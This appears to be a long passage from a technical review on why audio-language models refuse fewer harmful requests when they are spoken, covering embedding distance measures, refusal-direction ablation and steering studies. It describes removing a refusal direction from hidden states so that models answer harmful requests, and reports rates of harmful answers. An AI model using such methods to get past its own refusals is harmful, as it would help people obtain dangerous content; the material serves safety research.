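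The weak version can't explain lost refusals, because it also applies to models that keep them. Freeze-Omni and DiVA refuse nearly all spoken AdvBench requests, even though their speech vectors are not rows of the table. In *Implicit Multimodal Alignment*, Shukor and Cord (2024) gave frozen language models images, video and sound. The resulting vectors stayed in different regions from text vectors inside the models, but the models could perform tasks such as describing a sound.

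Shukor and Cord also examined whether other kinds of input use different parts of the network. They scored each weight by its own size and the strength of the signals reaching it, then compared the highest-scoring weights for different tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap was 0.69 between two sets of questions about pictures, and 0.67 between one of those sets and a sound-captioning task. The scoring method produces some of this overlap, because a weight's size is the same for every input. Even so, the result is evidence against the idea that unfamiliar vectors bypass the weights that safety training adjusted.

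The strong version of this explanation is that spoken harmful requests produce hidden states in which the learned refusal no longer works. This could be false even for audio vectors that are far from every row of the embedding table. Foo and Lee found that refusal of spoken requests depends most on the backbone's middle-to-late layers, and the earlier layers may already have made speech and text similar enough for refusal to work.

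Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction*, give the strong version a mathematical form. They take $n$ pairs, each made up of a typed request $t_i$ and a request $o_i$ with the same meaning in another modality, and average the difference between their hidden states at layer $l$:

$$d^{l} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(h^l(o_i) - h^l(t_i)\big).$$

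They then remove whatever part of this average lies along the refusal direction $r^l$:

$$g^{l} = d^{l} - \frac{d^{l} \cdot r^{l}}{r^{l} \cdot r^{l}}\, r^{l}.$$

This leaves a sideways shift, at right angles to the refusal direction.

A shift backwards along $r^l$ would weaken refusal in an obvious way. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar failure in image models, where the boundary between refusing and answering still works but harmful requests with images often land on the wrong side of it. Guo and colleagues focus on the sideways shift. As it grows, the harmful requests that a model refuses and those that it answers become harder to tell apart along the refusal direction. The reason for this effect is less obvious, because a sideways shift by construction leaves the component along the refusal direction unchanged.

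### A toy example

A small example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose a hidden state has only two coordinates. The first measures how harmful the request appears, and the second contains whatever changes when the request arrives as sound. The model divides the state by its length and refuses if the first coordinate of the result is above 0.8. The score for a state $x = (x_1, x_2)$ is therefore

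$$s(x) = \frac{x_1}{\sqrt{x_1^2 + x_2^2}}.$$

| The same harmful request | State | Length | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed | (3, 0) | 3.00 | 1.00 | model refuses |
| Spoken | (3, 4) | 5.00 | 0.60 | model answers |
| Spoken, with half the shift removed | (3, 2) | 3.61 | 0.83 | model refuses |

The first coordinate is 3 in every row, so the model represents the same amount of harm each time. Speech makes the state vector longer, and dividing by the greater length lowers the score. Refusal returns once the second coordinate falls below 2.25, so the correction doesn't have to remove the whole shift.

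Without the division, the shift would make no difference. If the model simply refused whenever the first coordinate was above 2.4, it would refuse in all three cases. The same is true for any refusal direction $r$ and any shift $g$ at right angles to it, because

$$r^\top (x + g) = r^\top x + r^\top g = r^\top x.$$

A sideways shift at the point where the model checks for harm matters only if the check includes a nonlinear step, such as division by length. If there are more layers between the shift and the check, their matrices may instead mix the coordinates and turn part of the sideways shift into a shift along the refusal direction.

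Real language models do contain such a step. Each layer normalizes the hidden state before the attention and MLP steps, roughly by dividing it by its length and then multiplying it by learned factors. Arditi and colleagues leave this out of their formulas for simplicity, but Shukor and Cord include it. Guo and colleagues also found a real counterpart to the toy correction. Subtracting the sideways shift at one layer cannot change the refusal component there, but it increased that component in later layers.

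A model can stop refusing harmful spoken requests even when its states still distinguish them from harmless ones. Suppose the example also includes a harmless request whose state is (−3, 0) when typed and (−3, 4) when spoken. Its score changes from −1.0 to −0.6, so the difference between the harmful and harmless requests shrinks from 2.0 to 1.2. Any threshold between −0.6 and 0.6 would still separate the two spoken requests, so a researcher who examined their states could tell them apart. The model answers both because their scores are below 0.8, the threshold it keeps from text.

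The result also depends on the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the model would refuse the spoken request despite the full shift. Two models could therefore have equally large shifts and very different refusal gaps. The out-of-distribution explanation could thus hold for some models even though VoxSafeBench found that many others lose few refusals when requests are spoken.

### A projector that learned to get answers

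Refusals could also disappear because of what developers trained the projector to do. They typically use recordings $s$ paired with the answers $y$ that they want, and adjust $P$ to make those answers as likely as possible:

$$\min_P \; -\sum_{(s,\,y)} \log p_f\big(y \mid P(A(s))\big).$$

If none of the answers is a refusal, this training does not penalise vectors that make the backbone less likely to refuse in general. The projector might then learn to produce vectors that push the backbone towards answering, whatever words they convey. Fathullah and colleagues write that their audio encoder "effectively needs to learn how to prompt the LLM", and a prompt can contain instructions as well as a question. The push would work like an instruction to begin with "Absolutely! Here's", but nobody would have written it and there would be no text to inspect.

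Input vectors can change how often a frozen model refuses. In *Sysformer* (2025), a small trained module adapts the system prompt for each request while the language model's weights stay fixed. The module greatly reduced refusals of harmless requests in three models that already refused harmful ones, including Llama-3.1-8B, and increased refusals of harmful requests in two others, Zephyr-7B and Phi-3.5-mini. But this module was trained specifically to affect refusals, so it doesn't follow that ordinary speech training has a similar effect by accident.

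The target answers may also include unplanned refusals. Fathullah and colleagues used Llama's own responses to audiobook transcripts as targets, and many of the transcripts were fragments that made little sense as prompts. One was an old-fashioned sentence ending in a signature, and Llama apologized and said it could not provide a forged signature. Such responses give the audio encoder some training examples that pair speech with a refusal, which a set of purely helpful answers would not.

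### A request that the model did not understand

The third explanation is that the backbone never received the harmful request in a recognisable form. The projector may have lost or distorted the word that made it harmful. The refusal mechanism could then be working correctly on a request that seemed innocent. Wei and colleagues used a separate label, "unclear", when judging jailbreaks in which a model didn't understand the prompt or answered a different question, such as how to make a bath bomb when the user had asked about a bomb.

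Aloufi and colleagues allow for such cases by reporting refusal and attack success rates that account for comprehension. Zhang and colleagues made a similar check for image models. Two of their four models, Qwen2.5-VL and Llama-3.2-Vision, refused about 80% of harmful requests in text but fewer than half when the requests included images. An AI judge found that, depending on the model, 83% to 98% of the answers that were not refusals dealt at least partly with the harmful request, and only 1% to 16% were off topic. Misunderstanding therefore explains only a small part of the loss in those models. Models can misunderstand speech in different ways from images, so researchers need to repeat the check for each audio model.

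### What each explanation predicts

The three explanations predict different results in several kinds of test:

| Test | Out of distribution, strong version | Projector learned to get answers | Request not understood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the answers given in place of refusals | mostly on topic and harmful | mostly on topic and harmful | often off topic, vague or harmless |
| Compare requests with small and large shifts in hidden states | within one model, larger shifts go with more lost refusals | no fixed relation | a relation only where larger shifts go with recognition errors |
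| Move the hidden states for speech closer to those for text | refusals return | refusals return if the correction also removes the push towards answering | refusals do not return, because the harmful words are still missing |
| Give one backbone two projectors that are equally far from text but trained on different answers | similar refusal gaps | smaller gap for the projector whose training answers included refusals | similar gaps if both convey the words equally well |
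| Record the same request more clearly | little change | little change | refusals return |

If the third test restored refusals, that would count against misunderstanding as the main cause, but it would fit both of the other explanations. The test subtracts the average difference between spoken and typed hidden states, which contains everything that systematically separates them. If the projector had learned a push towards answering, the subtraction would remove that push along with any harmless difference between sound and text. Guo and colleagues' sideways correction narrows the possibilities a little, because it leaves out any push that acts directly along the refusal direction at that layer. It would still include a push that only works against refusal in later layers.

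Comparing two projectors avoids this problem, but it requires training both and measuring their distance from text in a way that matters to the backbone. More than one explanation can also apply to the same request. If the projector blurs a harmful word, the backbone may represent the request as only mildly harmful, and a sideways shift too small to affect a clearly encoded request could then prevent a refusal.

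## How far are projected audio embeddings from text?

Projected audio embeddings can be close to text by one measure and far from it by another. The four main measures are cosine similarity, vector length, the nearest text token, and centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares patterns across a whole sentence. Researchers apply these measures to the embeddings and to the hidden states that the backbone computes from those embeddings.

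### What each measure captures

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Modality Gap*, use it alongside Euclidean distance, which depends on both direction and length:

$$\cos(x,y) = \frac{x^\top y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}, \qquad d(x,y) = \|x-y\|_2.$$

A cosine of 1 means that the vectors point the same way, and 0 means that they are at right angles. Suppose the state for a typed word is (3, 4), which has length 5, and two speech models produce different states for the same word when spoken:

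| Speech state | Length | Cosine with text | Euclidean distance from text |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 8) | 10 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| (4, 3) | 5 | 0.96 | 1.41 |

The first speech state is closer to text by cosine, and the second is closer by Euclidean distance.

Length has less effect than these distances suggest, because each layer normalizes a state before using it. After normalization, the speech state (6, 8) and the text state (3, 4) are the same vector, so the layer computes the same output from both. Length still matters when the layer adds this output to the original state. If the output is (−4, 3), the text state becomes (−1, 7), a turn of 45 degrees, while the speech state becomes (2, 11), a turn of only 27 degrees. A speech state that starts in the same direction as the text state can therefore end up in a different direction because it is longer.

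The nearest text token to an audio embedding is the one whose row in the embedding table has the highest cosine similarity to it. This token is easy to read because it is a word or part of one, but every vector has a nearest token, even if it is far from every row in the table. The backbone may also still be able to use a vector whose nearest token is meaningless. For deeper layers, researchers can instead multiply the hidden state by the output matrix, which gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

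CKA compares whole sequences. Hsu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence*, match the positions in a spoken question to the tokens of its typed version, keeping both in order. The matched speech states become the rows of a matrix $X$, and the text states become the rows of $Y$. They then compute

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\langle HKH,\, HLH\rangle_F}{\|HKH\|_F\,\|HLH\|_F}, \qquad K = XX^\top, \quad L = YY^\top.$$

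$K$ contains the dot products between the states at every pair of positions in the spoken question, and $L$ contains the same for the typed one. The matrix $H$ subtracts averages. The numerator multiplies the centered matrices entry by entry and sums the products, and the denominator scales the result to between 0 and 1. CKA is high when words that have similar states in the typed question also have similar states in the spoken one. Researchers can use it with any speech layer and any text layer because it compares only these patterns of similarity.

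The same property makes CKA a poor test of whether refusal still works. If the speech states were the text states rotated by 90 degrees in a plane, the cosine would be 0 at every position, but CKA would be 1. Adding the same vector to every speech state doesn't change CKA either, because $H$ removes it. A refusal direction is fixed, so a rotation could move the signal of harm away from it. A constant shift could also weaken refusal, as the earlier toy example showed.

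Cosine values need a baseline too. Shukor and Cord point out that the hidden states of unrelated texts already have high cosine similarity, because they all lie in a narrow cone. A high cosine between a recording and its transcript could therefore mean that the two share a meaning, or only that both lie in the cone. Most studies also average over a sentence, which hides small differences. For example, replacing "lock" with "clock" might barely change the average of a long question.

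### Direction and length in speech models

Xiang and colleagues trained eight speech models to see how these distances change. They connected the Whisper speech encoder to two Llama and two Qwen chat models through a two-layer projector, and trained each combination once with full fine-tuning and once with LoRA, on 1,604 hours of synthetic spoken instructions. They then gave each model the same questions typed and spoken, averaged the hidden states over each question, and compared the averages at every layer. In all eight models, cosine similarity rose with depth. Euclidean distance also rose, fastest in the deeper layers.

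Xiang and colleagues conclude that speech and text converge in direction but diverge in magnitude. The first part follows from the cosines, but the second doesn't follow from the distances. For two vectors of the same length $n$ and with cosine $c$,

$$d = n\sqrt{2(1-c)}.$$

Hidden states usually get longer with depth. In LLaMA-Omni, Hsu and colleagues measured lengths of about 5 at the eighth block and 40 to 45 at the last. Suppose a speech state and a text state both lengthen from 5 to 40 while their cosine similarity rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The distance between them grows from 5 to about 18, even though their lengths stay equal throughout.

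Direct measurements find that speech and text states differ in length, but normalization removes most of the difference before the backbone uses them. In Qwen2-Audio, speech states were up to 45 times as long as text states at some blocks, but after normalization the lengths differed by at most 25%. In MiniCPM-o, another open speech model, text states were longer at the last block, at around 700 against 545 for speech, and the ratio after normalization stayed below about 1.6 throughout.

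Cosine similarity doesn't rise with depth in every model. *Closing the Modality Reasoning Gap for Speech Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in Phi-4-Multimodal, the similarity between typed and spoken versions falls from layer to layer. The paper attributes this to small differences accumulating through the network. The difference from Xiang and colleagues' results could also come partly from the model's large LoRA additions for audio, or from the comparison including only cases that the model answered correctly.

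Xiang and colleagues also tested whether the direction and length of speech vectors affect answers. Using spoken factual questions and four of their models, they changed the speech vectors to match the corresponding text vectors in either direction or length, first for the three worst-matched vectors in each question and then for all the matched ones. Matching direction raised accuracy in five of the eight tests, made no difference in one and lowered it in two. Matching length lowered accuracy in seven of the eight. The highest score was 49.19%, which the LoRA version of Llama 3.1 8B reached when its three worst-matched vectors were changed to match text in direction. It scored 45.75% without the change and 53.16% on typed questions.

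One of their examples shows why distance is hard to interpret. When asked aloud what people speak in Brittany, a model answered that people in Britain speak English. After the researchers turned three vectors towards text, it answered Breton. The distance in this case came from a misheard name, so reducing it also gave the model the word it had missed. A distance measure can't distinguish this kind of error from a harmless difference between sound and text.

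### Similar patterns can lead to different answers

Hsu and colleagues used centered kernel alignment (CKA) to compare the internal representations of speech and text in Qwen2.5-Omni, MiniCPM-o, Qwen2-Audio and LLaMA-Omni, using spoken exam questions and reasoning puzzles. In the first nine of Qwen2.5-Omni's 28 layers, speech was unlike text at any layer. From layers 10 to 21 the two became much more similar, but the match between layers was imprecise. On the exam questions, each speech layer matched about six text layers almost equally well. MiniCPM-o showed the same pattern.

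To check that this similarity was real, Hsu and colleagues shuffled the text tokens' positions and repeated the measurement. CKA rose 0.09 to 0.13 more from the early to the middle layers with the correct order than with the shuffled order. In a stricter check, they used one state per question and compared correct pairs of typed and spoken questions with mismatched pairs. Only one of the four combinations of model and test met all the criteria, so the evidence for matching patterns within a question is stronger than the evidence for matching meanings between questions.

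Even where the patterns match, the model can answer differently for speech and text. Hsu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Omni on 1,000 reasoning puzzles and, at each layer, estimated how much more probable the right answer was than its competitor. The model solved 233 puzzles only when they were typed and 107 only when they were spoken. In the last six layers, the margin was on average 0.14 higher for text in the first group and 0.23 higher for speech in the second. The two versions of a puzzle could therefore look similar in the middle of the network and diverge near the end. Because the puzzles were grouped by the model's final answers, this result shows where the difference appears but doesn't explain its cause.

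Making speech look more like text can even reduce accuracy. When Hsu and colleagues adjusted the speech states at the input layer to have the same means and standard deviations as text, accuracy on the puzzles fell from 62.3% to 46.8%. The same adjustment at the last layer lowered it only to 61.2%. Some of the difference between speech and text at the input evidently carries information the model needs.

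For Qwen2-Audio, the measured similarity between speech and text depends heavily on the measure used. Xiang and colleagues found that the cosine between the model's speech and text states rose with depth, as in their own models. Hsu and colleagues found almost no similarity in its middle layers, with CKA no higher than 0.07 on exam questions in layers 10 to 21. Both findings can be correct because averaged states can point in similar directions by sharing a large common component, which CKA removes before comparing the individual positions.

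### Speech uses more vectors for the same words

Speech also takes more vectors per word than text, as in the earlier Freeze-Omni example. LLaMA-Omni uses 300 vectors for 30 seconds of sound. The recordings of the reasoning puzzles contain one word every 0.44 seconds, and at that rate LLaMA-Omni would use more than four vectors per word, whereas typed text usually needs one or two tokens. Each audio vector therefore carries only a small part of a word's meaning, and some represent only a pause.

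Some researchers blame this for the weaker performance of speech models. Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side*, cite an earlier study that attributes the gap to long speech sequences with sparse meaning. Their model, TextPro-SLM, gives the backbone an ordinary transcript and one extra vector that summarises how the words were spoken, which avoids most of the problem. It had the smallest gap between speech and text among the models they compared. They also trained the backbone to preserve its answers to text, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the input format.

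The extra vectors spread the model's attention more widely. Hsu and colleagues counted how many positions were needed to cover 90% of the attention from the position where Qwen2.5-Omni starts its answer. The typical count was 2.2 times as high for speech as for text in layers 7 to 21, and 3.7 times as high in layers 23 to 28.

Redundancy can also reduce a model's accuracy on typed text. When Hsu and colleagues typed every word of the exam questions twice, the model's score fell from 73.9% to 67.4%, and with eight copies of each word it fell to 51.2%. Every token came from the ordinary embedding table. However, people rarely write this way, so the strangeness of the text could have contributed as much to the drop as its length.

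Shortening the speech didn't clearly solve the problem. Playing the 1,000 puzzles 1.2 times faster corrected 151 wrong answers but made 129 right answers wrong. Merging similar speech vectors inside the model corrected 139 and made 154 wrong. Neither change in overall accuracy was distinguishable from zero. Spread-out attention might weaken refusal if the model has to pick out one harmful word from a long sequence, but exam questions and puzzles can't test this.

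### Frozen language models can use vectors that match no token

None of these speech studies measured a model whose backbone is known to be frozen. Xiang and colleagues changed the backbones of all their models, and training also changed the language model in LLaMA-Omni. Better evidence about frozen backbones comes mostly from research on images.

*Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models* (2021) turns an image into a short series of vectors that can be placed among text embeddings in any order. The language model can answer questions about images even though its weights don't change. *Grounding Language Models to Images for Multimodal Inputs and Outputs* (2023) freezes both the image encoder and the language model and trains only linear layers to connect them. The paper reports that freezing helps the system generalize to tasks with few or no examples.

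In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022) trained only a single linear layer between an image encoder and GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. They trained the layer for 15,000 steps on image captioning. With CLIP, one of the image encoders they used, GPT-J received 144 vectors per picture, none of which had to match a token. GPT-J could then describe pictures and answer questions about them. Systems that also trained the image encoder or the language model were not consistently better and were often worse.

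How well GPT-J could describe an image depended on the image encoder. Vectors from CLIP, which was trained on images with captions, conveyed fairly exact categories. Vectors from BEIT, which was trained on images alone, conveyed properties such as whether an animal was large or small, but GPT-J often couldn't use them to tell a hippo from an elephant. Merullo and colleagues take the success of a linear map as evidence that image and language models organise concepts in similar ways. The BEIT result suggests that a frozen language model given speech could identify the general topic of a recording but miss the detail that makes a request harmful.

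Shukor and Cord measured how far images, videos and everyday sounds remained from text inside frozen models. In Vicuna, the cosine similarity between these inputs and text was about 0.1 in the hidden states that pass from block to block. Inside the blocks it rose to about 0.45 and was highest just after the attention step. In a frozen version of the image model LLaVA-1.5, the corresponding figures were 0.15 and 0.58. The non-text vectors in Vicuna were also much longer than text vectors and changed less from layer to layer, as would be expected when a layer's output is added to a longer vector.

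Shukor and Cord explain the higher similarity inside the blocks partly by normalization, which brings the lengths of text and non-text vectors closer together. The attention and MLP steps can then process the two in similar ways, even though the hidden states to which they add their outputs remain far apart. Shukor and Cord also decoded the hidden states into probabilities over the vocabulary. The distributions for text and non-text inputs overlapped only partly at the first layer and grew further apart in later ones, so the backbone did not gradually translate images or sounds into text. They also cite work by Schwettmann and colleagues on individual neurons in text-only models that encode multimodal information.

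These image-text cosines are not estimates for speech. A recording contains the same words as its transcript, while an image overlaps in meaning with its caption, so speech and text could have a cosine considerably higher than 0.1.

### Distance and lost refusals

Distance from text therefore doesn't by itself predict whether a model will fail, or which models lose refusals. On exam questions, CKA between speech and text in LLaMA-Omni was between 0.40 and 0.66 across nearly all pairs of layers, far above the values in Qwen2-Audio's middle layers. But LLaMA-Omni refused few of the spoken AdvBench requests, while Qwen2-Audio refused as many spoken requests as typed ones. The comparison is rough, because the CKA values come from harmless questions and the two models were trained differently, but the result is the opposite of what we would expect if models whose speech embeddings were farther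 from text simply refused less.

The out-of-distribution explanation has to account for why a model can understand a harmful spoken request well enough to answer it but no longer refuse it. If unfamiliar vectors only made the backbone work less well in general, its answers would get worse too. Xiang and colleagues tested each model on both AdvBench and ordinary questions, so their results can be used to compare the loss of refusals with the loss of answer quality. The table gives the final percentages for their LoRA models, which stay closer to the original backbones than the fully fine-tuned ones.

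| Backbone | Harmful requests refused, typed | Harmful requests refused, spoken | Factual answers correct, typed | Factual answers correct, spoken | Multiple-choice answers correct, typed | Multiple-choice answers correct, spoken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 88.08 | 84.42 | 40.14 | 30.38 | 75.38 | 40.00 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.04 | 96.92 | 47.92 | 38.88 | 87.69 | 56.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97.69 | 79.66 | 51.54 | 40.33 | 76.92 | 22.64 |
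| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.42 | 96.92 | 53.16 | 45.75 | 81.10 | 49.01 |

In three of these four models, refusal carried over to speech better than answering did. Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate, for example, fell by 2.5 points, while its scores fell by 7.4 points on factual questions and 32 points on multiple-choice questions. Refusal also carried over better in all four fully fine-tuned models, whose refusal rates fell by between 0.2 and 1.2 points. This may be partly because refusing is easier. A model can recognise a blunt request for a bomb from one or two words, but it needs nearly every word of a multiple-choice question to answer it.

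Llama 3.2 3B comes closest to the failure this report tries to explain, because its refusal rate fell 18 points while its score on factual questions fell only 11. But its score on spoken multiple-choice questions was below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so it also had trouble following longer speech.

Refusals of spoken requests can also appear later in training than the ability to answer spoken questions. After 2,000 training steps, Qwen2.5 7B with LoRA answered 35.44% of spoken factual questions correctly, close to its final 38.88%. But it refused only 67.12% of spoken harmful requests, compared with 96.92% after 10,000 steps. It refused 99.04% of typed harmful requests at both points. Cosine similarity between speech and text rose over the same period, which fits the out-of-distribution explanation. But the projector and LoRA weights were still changing, and the model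 was learning to understand speech in general, so the rise in similarity may not explain the rise in refusals.

Freeze-Omni, whose backbone is strictly frozen, refuses nearly all the spoken AdvBench requests, so it doesn't show a model losing its ability to refuse before its ability to answer. In a test cited by Xiang and colleagues, its answers scored 48.28, against 78.13 for a speech recogniser combined with the same language model. That test transcribes Freeze-Omni's spoken replies before scoring them, so some of the gap may come from its speech output rather than its understanding.

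If a frozen model loses refusals on spoken requests but still answers well, the loss would need an explanation specific to refusal. Perhaps answering can draw on many features of the hidden states, while refusal depends heavily on a strong enough signal along a single direction. A small change in that direction could then prevent a refusal without making the request harder to understand. Cosine similarity, length, nearest tokens and CKA all describe the states as a whole, so they might not show such a change.

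## Does speech still reach the refusal mechanism inside the language model?

When an audio-language model refuses a spoken request, the refusal depends on the middle and later layers of its backbone. In the one model where researchers have compared refusals of spoken and typed requests, both depend on much the same direction in the hidden states. The main evidence comes from Foo and Lee, who removed parts of the hidden states and measured how much less likely the models became to refuse. However, they didn't test a frozen model that answers spoken requests it would refuse in writing.

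### Removing one direction at one layer

Foo and Lee made 588 pairs of spoken requests in 14 categories of harm. Each pair has a harmful request and a harmless one on the same subject, such as a request for malware and a question about how security teams contain malware. They generated the harmless requests from a fixed set of templates, and one synthetic voice read all the requests aloud.

They measured the tendency to refuse from the first token of the answer. Refusals usually start with words such as "I'm" or "Sorry", and helpful answers with words such as "Sure" or "Here". Let $\mathcal{R}$ be the set of refusing first tokens, $\mathcal{C}$ the set of compliant ones, and $z_t(x)$ the score that the model gives token $t$ after prompt $x$. The refusal margin is

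$$G(x) = \log \frac{\sum_{t \in \mathcal{R}} \exp z_t(x)}{\sum_{t \in \mathcal{C}} \exp z_t(x)}.$$

The margin is the logarithm of the ratio of the total probability of the refusing tokens to that of the compliant ones. At a margin of 0, the two are equally likely. The average margin for harmful requests in Qwen2.5-Omni was 6.85, which makes a refusing first token about 940 times as likely as a compliant one.

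Foo and Lee then computed a refusal direction for each layer they tested by subtracting the states for harmless spoken requests from those for harmful ones at the last position of the prompt. To test a layer, they removed its direction from the state at every position in that layer, then rescaled each state to its original length.

The projector has no such last position, so Foo and Lee averaged over all the audio vectors in each recording. Arditi and colleagues had removed a single direction from every layer at once, which shows that refusal depends on the direction but doesn't show at which layers. Foo and Lee changed one layer at a time to find out.

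They computed the directions from ten categories of harm and tested them on the 238 pairs in the other four. The results for Qwen2.5-Omni, whose backbone has 28 layers, were as follows:

| Where the direction was removed | Change in refusal margin |
|---|---|
| Projector, one direction | −0.013 |
| Projector, 16 directions together | −0.14 |
| Layer 8 | −0.10 |
| Layer 14 | −2.51 |
| Layer 16 | −7.10 |
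| Layer 17 | −9.19 |
| Layer 20 | −5.43 |

Removing the direction at layer 16 lowered the average margin to −0.25, so compliant first tokens became slightly more likely than refusing ones. Removing random directions changed the margin by at most 0.02. When Foo and Lee put back each request's original amount of the layer-16 direction, the margin recovered 95% of what it had lost. Adding the direction to harmless requests raised their margin by 7.24.

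The audio vectors still matter, despite the tiny effect at the projector. Replacing the audio encoder's whole output with zeros lowered the margin by 4.7 in a test on 16 recordings. Removing one direction at layer 16 lowered it more, possibly because a model that receives no speech may begin its answer with "I", which also counts as a refusing token. The projector result is what we would expect if the projector passes on the words and the backbone determines whether they are harmful. It could also mean that the projector represents harm in a way that a few fixed directions can't capture, such as a pattern spread over several positions.

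Finding information about harm in a model's hidden states doesn't show that refusal depends on it. The direction at layer 8 separated harmful from harmless recordings almost perfectly, but removing it barely affected refusal. Later layers may repair the loss. Removing the directions from layers 8 to 15 together lowered the margin by 6.01, but this doesn't prove that repair takes place, because layer 15 has a large effect alone. If a frozen model stopped refusing harmful spoken requests, a researcher might still be able to tell them from harmless ones in its early layers, but this wouldn't show that the signal had reached the layers on which refusal depends.

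### A direction from typed text works on speech

Foo and Lee also gave Qwen2.5-Omni's backbone the same requests as typed text and computed a second direction from them at layer 16. When the model processed speech, removing this text direction had 99% of the effect of removing the direction computed from speech. When it processed text, removing the speech direction had 73% of the effect of removing the text direction.

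The two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.76, or about 40 degrees apart. They can still have nearly the same effect on speech if they differ mostly in ways that don't matter for refusal. This comparison is more useful than overall similarity between speech and text because it measures the part of the hidden state that affects whether the model refuses.

Shared wording doesn't fully explain the effect. Foo and Lee rewrote some of the requests to keep their meaning but share few words with the originals. On 47 of these, removing a direction computed from other requests still had 75% of its usual effect. The model may still convert speech into something like an internal transcript and then refuse it as it would refuse text. That would be enough for refusals to carry over to ordinary spoken requests.

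For Qwen2.5-Omni, these results are evidence against the strong version of the out-of-distribution explanation, in which speech produces hidden states where learned refusal no longer works. But Foo and Lee don't say whether the model's backbone stayed frozen during audio training. If it didn't, that training could have led the backbone to process speech and text alike.

### The frozen model also receives a transcript

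Foo and Lee repeated the removals on four other models. The table gives the change in margin at the audio interface and at one of the most influential backbone layers. The last column gives the share of each model's original refusals that became harmful answers after a removal in the backbone.

| Model | Margin before removal | Change at audio interface | Change in backbone | Refusals that became harmful answers |
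|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 6.85 | −0.013 | −7.10 (layer 16) | 75% |
| Voxtral | 4.08 | −0.004 | −5.56 (layer 18) | 49% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 2.97 | – | −4.22 (layer 20) | 24% |
| Ultravox | 13.12 | +0.40 | −7.69 (layer 20) | 10% |
| DeSTA2.5 | 8.18 | −0.07 | −6.03 (layer 20) | 0% |

Foo and Lee computed and tested the direction for Audio Flamingo 3 on the same requests, so that model's figure isn't directly comparable with the others. In the other four models, removing a direction in the backbone had a far larger effect than removing one at the audio interface.

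DeSTA2.5 is the only one of the five models that Foo and Lee describe as having a frozen backbone. Its margin fell by 6.03, but none of its refusals turned into harmful answers. One reason may be that its margin started high, at 8.18. Subtracting the drop leaves about 2.2, at which a refusing first token is still about nine times as likely as a compliant one. The same subtraction leaves about 5.4 for Ultravox and −1.5 for Voxtral, which fits Voxtral's larger share of lost refusals. These estimates are rough because Foo and Lee measured the starting margins and the changes in separate runs. They also don't explain why Ultravox gave a few harmful answers and DeSTA2.5 gave none, even though Ultravox's estimated remaining margin is larger.

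Later layers can also restore a direction that was removed at only one layer. DeSTA2.5's refusals may therefore still depend on the direction, even though they continued after its removal.

DeSTA2.5 receives a transcript as well as audio, so the fall of 6.03 could come entirely from harmful words in the transcript. Repeating the test without the transcript would show whether audio embeddings can trigger refusal by themselves. Ultravox is better evidence because it relies on audio embeddings, but its backbone may not be frozen.

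### How much of the effect comes from harm?

Some of the 7.10 drop in Qwen2.5-Omni's margin comes from how Foo and Lee wrote the requests. The harmful ones are direct commands in natural language, while the harmless ones follow templates, so the direction between them reflects sentence form as well as harm. When they recomputed the direction using naturally written harmless requests from XSTest, removing it at layer 16 lowered the margin by only 1.79. Removing it at layer 8 still had a much smaller effect than at layer 16, at 0.03.

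A further check makes the smaller figure harder to interpret. Foo and Lee computed directions between groups of harmless requests, which shouldn't reflect any difference in harm. Removing these directions changed the margin by 0.47 on average, but by 1.89 in the most extreme of eight trials, so a direction unrelated to harm can produce a change as large as the 1.79 fall. But the harmless requests in XSTest are meant to catch models that refuse by mistake. If Qwen2.5-Omni leaned towards refusing some of them, subtracting their average would remove part of the refusal signal and make the effect look too small. Foo and Lee call the direction "refusal-linked" and don't claim that it represents harm alone.

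The margin also doesn't always match the full answer. Foo and Lee compared its sign with separate judgements of 180 answers from Qwen2.5-Omni, and the two agreed on 81%. Agreement was 97% when the margin was above 3 or below −3, but 70% for answers given after a removal, when the margin was often close to zero. Three other synthetic voices gave the same contrast between layer 16 and the projector, but Foo and Lee didn't test human speech.

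The choice of models limits the study most. Foo and Lee excluded LLaMA-Omni because it refused almost nothing, which left too few refusals to remove. Their method can show what a working refusal depends on, but to explain why a model fails to refuse, researchers would need to compare typed and spoken versions of the same request at the relevant layers. If the spoken version had less of the typed-text refusal direction, and adding the missing amount restored the refusal, that would be direct evidence that speech had failed to activate the mechanism.

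### Does SARSteer show the opposite?

*SARSteer*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, seems to contradict Foo and Lee. It reports that steering methods developed for text models fail on speech because harmful and harmless recordings produce very different hidden states. Steering means adding a chosen vector to a model's hidden states while it answers to change its behaviour.

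*SARSteer* computed the failed vectors from speech, using 100 pairs of harmful and harmless recordings, and tested them on 250 other harmful recordings, all accompanied by a typed sentence asking for detailed steps. The first vector was the model's average state for harmless requests minus its average state for harmful ones. The second was its average state for harmful requests it refused minus its average state for those it answered.

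The vector that worked used a typed refusal. *SARSteer* ran each harmful recording with and without the sentence "I cannot assist with that." added to the typed part of the prompt. With $a$ as the recording, $t$ as the typed instruction and $p$ as the refusal sentence, the vector at each layer is the average difference

$$\hat{v}^{\,l} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(h^l(a_i,\, t+p) - h^l(a_i,\, t)\big).$$

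To keep the model from refusing harmless requests, *SARSteer* then removed the ten main directions along which the states for harmless recordings vary. The table shows the percentage of spoken requests that received harmful answers under each method.

| Model | No steering | Harmless minus harmful | Refused minus answered | Typed refusal sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 51.6 | 84.0 | 90.8 | 10.8 |
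| Kimi-Audio | 15.6 | 72.4 | 30.7 | 10.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 42.0 | 58.8 | 52.3 | 31.2 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 7.2 | 62.8 | 15.2 | 5.2 |
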